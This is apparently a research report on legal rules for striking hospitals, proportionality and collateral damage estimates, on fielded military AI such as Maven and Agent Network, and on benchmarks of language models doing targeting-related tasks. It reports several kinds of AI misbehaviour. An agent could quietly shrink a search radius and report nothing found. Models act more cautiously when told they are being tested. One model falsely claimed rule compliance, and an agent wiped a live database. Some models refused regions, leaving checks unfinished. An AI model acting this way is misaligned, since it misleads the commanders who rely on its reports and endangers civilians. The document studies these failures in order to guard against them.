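The rule on warnings is in the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which the United States, Iran and Israel have all ratified, so it does not depend on the 1977 protocol. Under *Article 19* (1949), in the International Committee of the Red Cross's treaty database, a civilian hospital loses protection only if someone uses it to commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian duties, and only after a warning has gone unheeded.

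Firing a mortar from a hospital is clearly a harmful act, and so is storing ammunition there for healthy fighters. Harmful acts do not include treating wounded fighters, posting guards at the door, arming staff with light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, or keeping rifles taken from the wounded. Image-recognition software might detect armed men at the entrance, but that alone would not show whether the hospital was at risk of losing its protection.

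Suppose the attacker sends a warning at 10:00 with a two-hour limit, and the mortar crew leaves at 11:30. At noon, a program that checks only for a recorded warning and an expired deadline would classify the hospital as having lost its protection, even though the crew left in time. ICRC legal advisers Rao and Breitegger (2025), in *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals*, write that once the harmful acts stop, no military response against the hospital is allowed.

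Rao and Breitegger also hold that attackers cannot waive this warning on grounds of military necessity, even though giving it means losing surprise. The warning gives the people misusing the hospital a chance to stop, staff a chance to evacuate patients, and the attacker a chance to discover a mistake. They leave practical questions open, including who should receive the warning, through which channel, and how the attacker should judge compliance. US Army teaching has included an exception for troops who come under fire from a hospital. Article 19 contains no such exception, so the exception rests on the right of self-defence and would be a weak basis for a planned strike.

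Even after a warning goes unheeded, a hospital may be attacked only if it also meets the two-part test for a military objective, as *When loss of protection does not permit attack* (Jourdan, 2026) explains. According to an ICRC commentary, it is hard to imagine a harmful act that would not also make the hospital a military objective. Jourdan disagrees because some acts contribute to the fighting too indirectly or speculatively to meet that test. In such cases, forces could search the building for hidden weapons or disrupt military communications sent from it, but they could not bomb it. Jourdan adds that military manuals, including the American one, often do not clearly separate this test from the one for loss of protection.

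If the hospital meets both tests and becomes a lawful target, the attacker must still take precautions and weigh the expected harm to patients and staff. The hospital can also regain its protection later. Rao and Breitegger accept that repeated misuse may destroy the enemy's trust, but they would not rule out renewed protection even then.

### The estimate covers only one side of proportionality

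Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage. The CDE contains no figure for the advantage.

Suppose a rocket launcher stands beside a row of shops, and the analyst estimates that a strike would cause 4 civilian casualties. At 09:00 the launcher is loaded and aimed at a town. By 09:20 it has fired, its axle has broken and its crew has fled. If the same people are in the shops, the estimate is still 4, and the result of the no-strike check is also the same. Destroying the launcher at 09:00 might save dozens of lives, but at 09:20 it would achieve little, and 4 casualties could well be excessive.

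The casualty figure doesn't cover all the harm either. Article 51 includes damage to civilian objects as well as deaths and injuries. An unstaffed pumping station that supplies a city adds nothing to a casualty estimate, although losing it could be disastrous. Rao and Breitegger ask how planners should count the long-term effects on a population that loses its only maternity or intensive care unit. Sari notes in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* that lawyers have paid surprisingly little attention to what counts as incidental harm.

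Commanders may leave some people out of the proportionality judgement for legal reasons. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* criticises the Manual for generally not requiring commanders to weigh harm to military medical staff, wounded soldiers or military hospitals, even though forces may not attack them directly. A no-strike check could therefore correctly flag a military hospital beside a target, while a commander following the Manual left its patients out of the proportionality judgement.

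Attackers must still take precautions when the estimate is low. Sari describes proportionality as an absolute ceiling on expected harm, but attackers must also try to reduce harm that falls below it. If a delayed fuse would prevent the 2 casualties expected from a strike without weakening the attack, using the ordinary fuse would be unlawful even if 2 casualties were not excessive. The ICRC report of an expert meeting on proportionality likewise treats proportionality and precautions as separate conditions, and incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker meets both.

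The proportionality rule concerns expected harm, so a strike does not break it merely because ten people died, if the commander reasonably expected no casualties. A commander who expected excessive harm has broken the rule even if everyone survived. The quality of the estimate therefore matters legally. A commander who knows that estimates for crowded buildings usually come out too low would struggle to defend a low estimate for one as reasonable.

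### Can anyone write proportionality into software?

Some lawyers think proportionality always needs a commander's judgement of the particular situation. Others think people can make part of the judgement in advance, by setting limits that software then applies.

Shoker and Dorsey take the former view, arguing that turning complex assessments into numerical thresholds narrows commanders' judgement and steers them towards the machine's choice. Civilian lives and military advantage also have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the wider plan, which may change within the hour. The Manual partly supports this view, since it states that legal principles are less specific than rules and that people may interpret them differently in a given situation.

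Supporters of preset limits can point out that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require all of it to happen at the last moment. Senior commanders and lawyers can decide in advance, with time to think, how much harm a type of target could justify. The US casualty cutoff already worked similarly, although it determined who had to approve a strike rather than whether the strike was lawful. Armies also divide the judgement between people. According to Just Security, a 2016 revision of the Manual added a substantial discussion of how the commander who orders an attack shares proportionality assessments with subordinates.

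A casualty limit is set for a type of target, even though the military advantage of a strike depends on the specific target and when it is struck. This table shows how two possible limits would apply to the launcher, given an estimate of 4 casualties.

| Limit for rocket launchers | Loaded launcher at 09:00 | Broken launcher at 09:20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 casualties | The strike proceeds | The strike proceeds, although the harm may be excessive |
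| 0 casualties | The strike waits for a commander | The strike waits for a commander |

The higher limit allows quick approval but can allow an unlawful attack. The lower limit avoids that but adds a delay in which the loaded launcher may fire. More categories, such as "loaded" and "disabled", would help, but someone would have to assign the right one.

Opponents of preset limits have a strong reply in the case of the targeting team that relabelled a house as a weapons factory after someone saw children on its roof. It shows that people can choose whatever category gets a strike approved. Supporters can reasonably answer that the team was exercising the same human judgement of military value that opponents want to preserve, and that a change of category at least leaves a record that a reviewer can question.

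Both replies suggest a limited role for software, which can reliably stop a strike whose estimated collateral damage exceeds a limit and send it to a commander. An estimate below the limit does not prove that the strike is proportionate unless someone has also assessed what that particular attack would achieve.

### Software that drafts the legal case

Press reports suggest that software has begun to produce legal reasoning as well as estimates. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Guardian report that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Noon Post later retold this account but identified the tool as Anthropic's language model Claude and described its task as providing "preliminary legal justification".

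Someone who evaluates the grounds for a strike may find none, while someone who writes a justification starts by assuming that the strike should go ahead. The reports are too vague to show which of these the software does. "Automated reasoning" could describe anything from a checklist of completed approvals to a written legal argument.

Drafting, reviewing and deciding are easy to confuse. For the building with three families inside, a language model might write that the database lists a militia office, the no-strike check is clear, the estimate is "low", and the strike is therefore lawful. The first three statements accurately report what the systems returned, but the conclusion does not follow from them. The Brennan Center warns that such models can generate false or misleading analysis that sounds persuasive, so commanders and analysts are more likely to accept it.

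A military lawyer reviewing the draft would need to look for what it leaves out, such as when anyone last confirmed that the militia was there and what destroying the office would achieve. The lawyer would also need some evidence from outside the draft, since the same platform may have proposed the target, run the checks and written the summary from one outdated record.

Drafting software could still help with the review by listing the age of each source, noting that nobody has stated the expected advantage, and setting out the best case against the strike. But the review needs people. Shoker and Dorsey report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps during the Iran war, and that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025.

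The commander makes the decision, and has to accept or reject the lawyer's advice and judge whether the harm would be excessive. A commander who signs a finished legal summary without considering its reasons has decided only formally, but is still responsible for the decision.

### Who is legally responsible

Article 57 places its duties on people who plan or decide on attacks, so a commander cannot transfer them to a program. The duties also extend beyond the person who gives final approval. The speaker at the IIHL roundtable argued that they apply to anyone with the authority and practical ability to take a precaution, although some states have said that certain precautions concern only higher levels of command. Under the speaker's view, an officer who sets the search radius for a no-strike check could share the responsibility.

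Commanders often rely on intelligence that others collected, but they must still assess its reliability. Gbele argues that they must now also assess the reliability of the AI systems that process it. In her view, leaving the final decision to a human does not satisfy this duty if an opaque or poorly tested system has shaped the information that person sees. This standard is demanding for a commander who did not choose the software and cannot inspect it. It is more realistic as a duty of the armed forces as a whole, which can test a system before issuing it. Shoker and Dorsey similarly place the burden on states to show that their tools comply with the law.

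A state can breach the law of war without any individual committing a crime. The legal scholar Bo (2026) explains in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. Prosecutors must also prove a guilty state of mind, which is notoriously hard, though gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

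AI could make such a case harder to prove, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a system reached its recommendation or how much an officer relied on it. Bo suggests better decision logs would help. She also argues that setting up a platform with outdated data, or failing to use its features for flagging old records, would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

If a strike passes a check that used current data, the record of that check may help show that the commander acted reasonably. But if the software flagged the data as ten years old and an officer dismissed the warning, the record could be evidence against that officer.

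## What would language-model agents do in these checks, and what has been fielded?

The US military uses language models in its targeting software, but the public record does not show one running a no-strike check or preparing a collateral damage estimate (CDE) for a real strike. The Pentagon has announced agents that will turn intelligence into options for an attack, and Palantir has demonstrated software that comes closer to these checks. Reporters have described in less detail what language models did during the 2026 Iran war.

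### The agents the Pentagon has announced

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network, a project to build agents for battle management and targeting. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, for Europe, and for Central and South America. The project builds on technology from Palantir and from Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating AI tools and is led by military and intelligence veterans.

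The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". Officials say the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. This promise doesn't cover the work that leads up to a decision, so an agent could search the no-strike list (NSL), produce the estimate and rank the options, as long as a commander chose among them.

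The Pentagon also promises rigorous testing and names "the reduction of collateral risk" as a priority, but it does not mention no-strike checks or damage estimates.

Agent Network seems to be at an early stage. CDAO describes the project on its website as "development and experimentation", covering work from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. According to the MeriTalk reporter Lisbeth Perez, it will start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", with people in supervisory roles. Units would share agents over a common network instead of each building their own.

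Other projects are further along but have less to do with strikes. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), who heads CDAO, told Congress in May that the Pentagon had deployed more than 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. He said some of them give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, but he did not connect that guidance to decisions about particular targets. He also said his office and US European Command were still developing an "agentic" system for the command's operations.

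The number of agents is weak evidence of what they can do. In September an official with access to GenAI.mil complained that "I can't build agents" there (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Another official, who works on intelligence security, told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

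### Language models inside Maven

All US combatant commands use the Maven Smart System, which has replaced between six and ten older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven matters for agents because they can use only the data and programs they can reach, and it puts many of these in one place.

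*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the most detailed public description of Maven's language-model tools. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building and releasing functions that run on a language model. A command could probably use these tools to build an assistant that searches the no-strike list, but CSIS does not report that any command has.

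Palantir's demonstrations show more than has been reported in use. A 2023 video of features the company then planned to build shows an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield, receiving proposed courses of action and moving parts of the plan forward from the same screen. The demonstration that comes closest to the checks shows the Target Workbench AI looking for signs of civilians in documents and images. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a training squadron at Nellis Air Force Base tested an AI tool that gives recommendations to dynamic targeting teams in June 2025, but did not specify whether the tool used a language model.

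In the Iran war, US forces used Maven with Anthropic's model Claude, but accounts differ on how much Claude did. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps synchronise Maven's other programs and does not recommend targets. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, describes a larger role. In an NPR interview excerpted in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, she says Claude can help with everything short of signing off on a target, including planning courses of action and pairing weapons with targets.

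Both accounts could be right if Claude mostly starts other programs and explains their results. One program might rank the weapons while Claude decides when to run it and which results to show. Claude would still have some influence over what the commander sees. Weapon pairing is also closely related to collateral damage estimation, because analysts prepare an estimate for each weapon under consideration. However, neither account connects Claude with the estimates or the NSL.

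Two other sources do connect Maven with the checks. RUSI's researchers list damage estimates among the tasks of Maven's tools, but they do not specify which tools use language models, and a conventional program such as DCiDE would fit their description. According to *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Maven's map can show places on the no-strike list. This makes a check easier, but someone still has to compare those places with the target.

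The models used in Maven have changed since the war began. In April, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Claude let users query Maven in ordinary language. By then, Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over Anthropic's limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that all Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier. Vincent quotes him saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok "way faster". He did not compare the models' accuracy.

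Some reports overstate Grok's part in the war. According to L'Orient Today, Stanley said in a sworn statement in June that Grok was already in use within Maven. The statement supported the government's side in a lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre, so the government had a reason to stress how much it needed Grok. Stanley credited Maven as a whole with helping US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The headline of eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* credits Grok too, although the article notes that the court documents do not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions.

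| System or function | Stage | Reported connection to the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | Announced; in development and experimentation | Lower collateral risk is a stated aim |
| European Command's agentic project | In development in May 2026 | None |
| AI that scans documents for civilians | Demonstrated by Palantir | Confirmed detections can feed the search around a target |
| Claude in Maven | Used in the Iran war | Help with weapon pairing and other steps before sign-off |
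| Grok in Maven | In use by June 2026 | None |
| Damage estimation tools on Maven | Listed by RUSI | Direct, but nothing shows that they use a language model |

Secrecy may explain some of these gaps. Commands could have built agents for the checks on classified networks without disclosing them, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that none exist.

### One target, step by step

The earlier warehouse example shows what an agent could do in the checks. The NSL puts the clinic 50 metres from the aimpoint, and with a delayed fuse the collateral hazard area reaches 40 metres, so the estimate is "low". Suppose the aid group running the clinic moved it last month to a building 30 metres from the aimpoint. The group sent an email about the move, but nobody has updated the list.

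An agent would work through six steps. Some suit fixed code, meaning ordinary software that applies the same written rules every time. Others need a language model because their input is free text.

Fixed code should query the no-strike list and the restricted target list (RTL), using a standard query that always asks for every protected category. If a language model wrote a new query for each target, it might ask for hospitals and schools but forget clinics, and the results would still look complete. A model could be more useful with the RTL, where a condition may be a sentence such as "consult the embassy before any attack at night". The model could compare that condition with the plan, and fixed code could look up whether the embassy had replied.

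Palantir's radius search already uses fixed code to search around the target, but an agent might change the settings. If an agent told to clear targets quickly got 40 places from the first search, it could try a smaller radius and report that the second search found nothing. The program should therefore calculate the radius from the weapon and the size of nearby sites, and reject a smaller one from the agent.

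A language model is most useful in these checks for reading unstructured material. The aid group's email gives the clinic's new location only as "the old textile store behind the bakery", without coordinates. A model can identify this as a change of address and extract the date and description. It can then query a mapping program for nearby bakeries, and an image analyst can look for a building behind one of them.

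The model could also miss the email, pick the wrong bakery or mistranslate a word. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer about a fictional attack, shows how a translation error could spread. Software translates a text message in a regional dialect as "launching soon", which sets off an emergency procedure. The analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is away, so nobody checks the translation. A mistranslation could also hide a protected site, for example by turning "clinic" into "office". The agent should show the original sentence beside its translation so that such errors are easier to catch.

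**Reconcile the conflict.** The list and the email now give two locations. A language model can set out the possible explanations: the clinic may have moved, the group may run two clinics, or the email may be about another town. It should not choose between them. If it kept the official location, it would discard the only correct record, and if it changed the entry to the new location, it could remove protection from a building that patients still use. A fixed rule can treat both buildings as protected until a named person settles the question.

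A model might also count five news articles as five confirmations when all of them repeat one press release. Reviewers made the same mistake with several databases before the Belgrade bombing. Fixed code can catch exact copies, but a model may be better at detecting that differently worded articles rely on the same source.

To run the estimate, the agent should pass the inputs to the CDE program, which does the arithmetic. In the Defense One article on Agent Network, the former software executive Vishal Sikka argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. Using another program for the calculation avoids much of this problem, but the model can still give that program the wrong numbers.

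Take the small office building near the warehouse, with its nearest wall 19.5 metres from the aimpoint. The affected floor is 200 square metres, or 2,152.8 square feet, and the formula works in square feet:

correct estimate = (2,152.8 ÷ 1,000) × 3.716 × 1.0 = 8 casualties

If the agent entered the area as 200 without converting it:

wrong estimate = (200 ÷ 1,000) × 3.716 × 1.0 = 0.74, rounded up to 1 casualty

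The program would have calculated correctly from the number it received, and an estimate of 1 looks plausible. Fixed code should therefore copy areas and coordinates directly from the mapping software, so the model never has to retype them.

A language-model agent could draft the summary for the approver. A useful draft would say, for example, that the listed clinic is 50 metres away and outside the hazard area, that an email from last month appears to put a clinic about 30 metres away, and that nobody has resolved the difference. That would give the approver a reason to stop, whereas "No protected sites affected" would not. Fixed code should fill in the distances, dates and casualty figures, while the model explains what is uncertain. The model's worst mistake here would be to leave something out, because every sentence in the draft could be true and the approver would still not know that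 the email existed.

Small error rates add up over several steps. Suppose a model did all six steps and got each one right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors. It would get all six right about 94 percent of the time (0.99⁶), so about 59 targets in 1,000 would have at least one error. If fixed code did the query, the search and the calculation without error, the model would do only three steps and the number would fall to about 30. These figures are invented, and real errors would often be related, since a wrong location in the third step would also spoil the fifth.

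An agent should also have read-only access to the lists. Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company and edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that agents can do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also described a company whose agent wiped a live database. An agent with permission to edit the NSL could delete an entry it mistook for a duplicate, and every later check would then miss that place.

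### What a database query cannot find

A language model can connect descriptions that have no words in common, which a database query would miss because it looks for matching terms. This helps when someone in the system knows about a protected place but nobody has entered it in the right field.

| Information available | Result of a query for protected sites | What a language model could add |
|---|---|---|
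| An analyst's note that children arrive at a building at eight and leave at one | Nothing | A suggestion that the building may be a school |
| A hospital with differently spelled names on two lists | Two hospitals, or one if only one list has the right code | A suggestion that they are the same place |
| A record coded as a barracks, with a remark that the unit left | A barracks | A warning that the code and the remark conflict |
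| A family sheltering in an office, which nobody has reported | Nothing | Nothing |

The model's suggestions would need checking, because a building where children arrive every morning might also be a sports club. Neither the query nor the model can reveal the family in the last case. That would take new information, such as a drone's view of the office.

A program could also search a public map for schools, clinics and places of worship around the target and list those that have no match on the NSL. Fixed code can do the search, and a language model can help match names across languages and spellings. The comparison could reveal missing or outdated NSL records with little effort. But the people who edit public maps make mistakes too, and an enemy could label an ammunition store as a clinic. So a mismatch is a reason to look at the building again, but it doesn't establish what the building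 is.

### Alerts that could protect civilians

In their 2022 report for CNA, Lewis and Ilachinski proposed four AI functions to address causes of civilian harm they had seen in real operations. All four rely mainly on image analysis, so they do not require a language model.

The first function would keep monitoring the wider area around a target and send an alert when people enter it. Drone operators often zoom in just before a strike, which makes it easier to miss someone walking towards the target. In Afghanistan, forces dealt with this problem by switching the camera to a wider view before deciding to attack, but that depended on the operator remembering to do it.

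The second would look for changes since the CDE. Days or weeks can pass between an estimate and a strike, and Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard process or tool for checking whether anything had changed. Software could compare the images used for the estimate with the latest ones and flag, for example, that several more vehicles are now parked beside a house. Cars come and go all day on a busy street, so someone would have to decide which changes deserve an alert.

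Another alert would warn a drone crew that they are now following a different vehicle. The last function would recognise protective symbols such as the red cross and red crescent. Crews can miss these when they concentrate on a threat or use an infrared camera, which makes colours hard to tell apart. Australian forces have already tested symbol recognition in the field. A symbol does not prove that a building is protected, because the occupants may be misusing the symbol, but an alert gives the crew a reason to check.

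An agent could connect these alerts to the two checks. If the software detected new vehicles beside the office, an agent could search recent reports for an explanation, rerun the estimate with more occupants and send both results to the approver. Fixed code should trigger this work and hold the strike until someone responds, so that the agent cannot dismiss the change as unimportant.

Lewis and Ilachinski thought AI might also help with what they call tactical patience, taking time to verify a target when nothing forces an immediate attack. In one of their examples, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew moved to another angle, saw that the two were children and did not fire. Software could prompt a similar pause when certain risk factors are present. Lewis and Ilachinski thought that finding a different way to achieve the mission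 was too open-ended a task for the AI of 2022. That limit looks dated now that language models can propose such alternatives, though their proposals may be bad even when they are well written.

They also tested their ideas against a US drone strike in Kabul that killed civilians, and concluded that several of the functions might have helped prevent the deaths. This is suggestive at best, since they already knew what had gone wrong and could pick the alerts that matched. A fair test would also count how often the same alerts went off when no civilian was in danger.

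There is little sign so far that military AI has protected civilians in practice. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Project Maven's AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Project Maven began as a way to find objects in drone video, so this finding counts against the general claim that better detection makes strikes safer, but it is weaker evidence about software built to find civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski reported in 2022 that they did not see militaries choosing new capabilities for their value in protecting civilians.

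## How well do language models perform the tasks involved?

Language models do well on questions about the law of war but much worse on long tasks that require finding every relevant fact and completing every step. This matters for no-strike checks and collateral damage estimates (CDEs), where an omission can lead to deaths. The evidence is indirect, since most of it comes from simulated wars, exam questions and civilian work such as map analysis and share trading.

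### Choosing targets in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets language models would choose in a simulated air war. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take three of 30 actions. Fifteen of these were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, both from 2024, and Google's Gemini-2.5, from 2025.

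Two of the measures count strikes:

civilian target rate = strikes on civilian targets ÷ number of simulations

dual-use target rate = strikes on dual-use targets ÷ number of simulations

Striking a purely civilian target violates the principle of distinction, but striking a dual-use target may be lawful. The second rate therefore measures how often a model makes choices that require careful judgement of proportionality.

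Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a simulated non-combatant casualty value (SNCV), the average civilian toll of three real attacks on similar places. It ranges from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The SNCV is a casualty figure, unlike the similarly named US NCV, which was a threshold for approval. A model's mean SNCV is the average over all the civilian and dual-use strikes it chose.

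| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian target rate | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Two-thirds | About a third | One-sixth |
| Dual-use target rate | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean SNCV, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean SNCV, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1's civilian target rate was clearly higher than Gemini-2.5's, but GPT-4o's rate varied too much to distinguish it from either. The models' dual-use rates did not differ significantly. Expected harm per strike rose during the simulations for all three models, which is a reason for caution about agents that work on one problem for a long time.

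Each simulation allowed at most 252 actions (6 countries × 14 turns × 3 actions), so civilian strikes made up at least about 1.4 percent of LLaMA-3.1's choices. The menu listed targets such as "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital", so none of these strikes came from failing to recognise a protected place.

The simulation can compare models and show that some will choose an obviously civilian target without being ordered to, but not how often an agent would miss a clinic in a target folder. The models played governments rather than analysts, and a menu with so many strikes may have encouraged them to attack. Drinkall acknowledges this and notes that the study has no human players for comparison.

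### Knowing the law and applying it

GPT-4o looks much safer in tests that ask directly for help breaking the law than in simulations. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, asked eight models to help violate humanitarian law, for example by advising on how to target civilians. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the 322 requests, and GPT-4o refused over 98 percent. But GPT-4o chose civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The simulations are closer to an agent's work in a targeting system, because operators are unlikely to ask it openly to hit a hospital.

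GPT-4o also shared the top score, 95.4 percent, in a multiple-choice exam on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave the exam's 519 questions to 21 models, and the lowest score was 81.1 percent. Most of the models were small or old, and the newest included GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, both from 2025.

One question describes a strike that would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage, then asks which rule applies. The right answer is that the harm must not be excessive and that the attacker must take feasible precautions. A model can pick this answer without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive, which is the hard part for a commander. Johns and colleagues accept that a high score shows a model is competent at structured questions, not that it is ready for use.

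*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine newer models a harder test, asking each to write a plan for each of 136 anonymized episodes from wars since 1945. Three language models graded the plans using checklists from military lawyers. The compliance score measures how often the plans respected a legal limit when one applied.

| Result in early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama-3.2-3B, small enough for a laptop |
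|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance score | 92.0% | 88.5% | 85.0% | 31.0% |
| Legal limits identified | 90.4% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 25.4% |
| Scenarios refused | 8.1% | 18.4% | 10.3% | 1.5% |

All of these models now have successors. The gap between the large and small models is too wide to be explained by grading error, but the gaps among the top three are less certain. In a trial on 27 scenarios, individual graders using the checklists agreed with human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time. All three graders were also among the models tested.

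Models that identified more of the legal limits also broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations come from failing to notice a limit. If they are right, software could prevent some violations by showing the model the no-strike list (NSL) entry. Reasoning before answering also raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models capable of it.

Refusals can also leave gaps. All three commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. An agent that stops work in one region must report the check as unfinished, because users could mistake a blank result for a check that found no problems.

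### Models can behave differently in a test

Good results may also reflect how models respond to being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's average dropped.

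The sentence also changed which factor most influenced the answers. The chance of success had the most influence in 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the most influence in 12 when it was included, mainly because success and public support counted for less. Starting a war is a very different decision from checking a target, so the size of the effect may not be the same for target checks. But a model that seems cautious in an openly labelled safety test could still be less cautious in actual use.

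A single run is not enough to judge how well a model performs. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that eight leading models often changed their answers to the same nuclear policy scenario between runs.

### Following a written rule to the end

An agent in a targeting system has to obey rules at every step, even when they make its goal harder to reach. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using simulated share trading in September 2026. Models traded for 30 steps under written rules, and a program rejected any order that broke them. In some sessions, the instructions urged the model to maximise profit.

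The program rejected an average of 8.9 percent of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5 percent from Claude Fable and 18.9 percent from Kimi K3. Some orders were rejected because the program also used details that the models had not received. Others were rejected because the models failed to apply a rule they had been given. For example, the older DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a share had risen 15.4 percent, which was past the 10 percent limit for trading, but still tried to sell it and wrote that the order complied with every rule.

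This is another reason to have ordinary code enforce the search radius in a no-strike check, because an agent could state the right distance but search a smaller one.

A second agent might catch such errors too, but the first agent's explanation can mislead it. Luo and colleagues asked models to review 128 orders that the program had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of them when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it accepted 19. With an added instruction to check explicitly, it accepted 2. The other three models showed no clear change.

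The models also relied on names. In a separate test of spotting market manipulation in trading records, their scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points when neutral labels replaced account names that hinted at each trader's role. A model might similarly recognise a clinic from the word "clinic" in a record but overlook one listed only by building number. A simple statistical program trained on 900 labelled examples beat all the language models at spotting manipulation. Where a command has enough reliable examples, a narrow tool like this may be the better choice.

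*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) argues that agents learn to neglect required procedures because current tests reward them for finishing a task whether or not they followed the procedure. An agent judged by the number of target folders it completes could learn to skip a second search.

### Working with maps and tools

The checks also depend on measuring distances, matching coordinates and running map software operations in the right order. *GISAgentBench* (2026) tested six agents on 349 map-analysis tasks based on questions that working analysts had asked on a professional forum. The agents had 128 software tools, and the best agent fully solved 32.7 percent of the tasks. Most failures occurred because agents left out operations or did them in the wrong order. Badly formed instructions to the tools caused fewer failures.

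*GeoAgentBench* (2026), which has 53 tasks and 117 tools, puts more weight on the settings an agent gives each tool and treats correct settings as the main condition for success. An agent could miss the clinic near the warehouse if it failed to convert two sets of coordinates to the same system, or if it entered a search radius in metres where the tool expects feet.

These tasks are harder than a no-strike check in one respect, because each needs its own plan, while a check follows the same steps every time. The low scores are therefore evidence against letting an agent design a new check for each target, but much weaker evidence against using an agent that follows a fixed procedure.

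### Reading documents that disagree

The closest test to reading a target folder is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which covers military planning. It gave twenty recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ten invented crises. Each came with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. The models had to write the brief that a military staff prepares before it proposes a plan. A language model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by experts.

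The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Results depended heavily on where the answer was. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Where the answer was | Requirements met, all models | Comparable fact in a target folder |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58.1% | The NSL gives the clinic's address |
| Spread over several documents | 49.0% | An email shows that the address is out of date |
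| Not stated, so the model had to infer it | 33.4% | Children's daily arrivals suggest an unlisted school |

About 60 percent of the failures were outright omissions. A reviewer who reads only the finished brief would struggle to notice them, because an omission leaves no false sentence in the text. The models met only 72 percent of the requirements on the limits that a plan must respect, even though this was one of the areas where they did best.

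Part of the shortfall may come from the 3,000-word limit, since length affected scores much more when there was no limit. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test briefs written by people, so the scores do not show that a human staff would do better. A no-strike check is a narrower task, and an agent searching only for protected places might miss fewer of them.

Models were also weak at admitting uncertainty. The experts had listed specific mistakes that a brief should avoid, such as presenting a moderately confident judgement as a confirmed fact. Models made these mistakes in more than a quarter of the cases where they could. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, about three per brief, but ranked fifth for covering what a brief should contain, so a command choosing a model would need to consider both measures.

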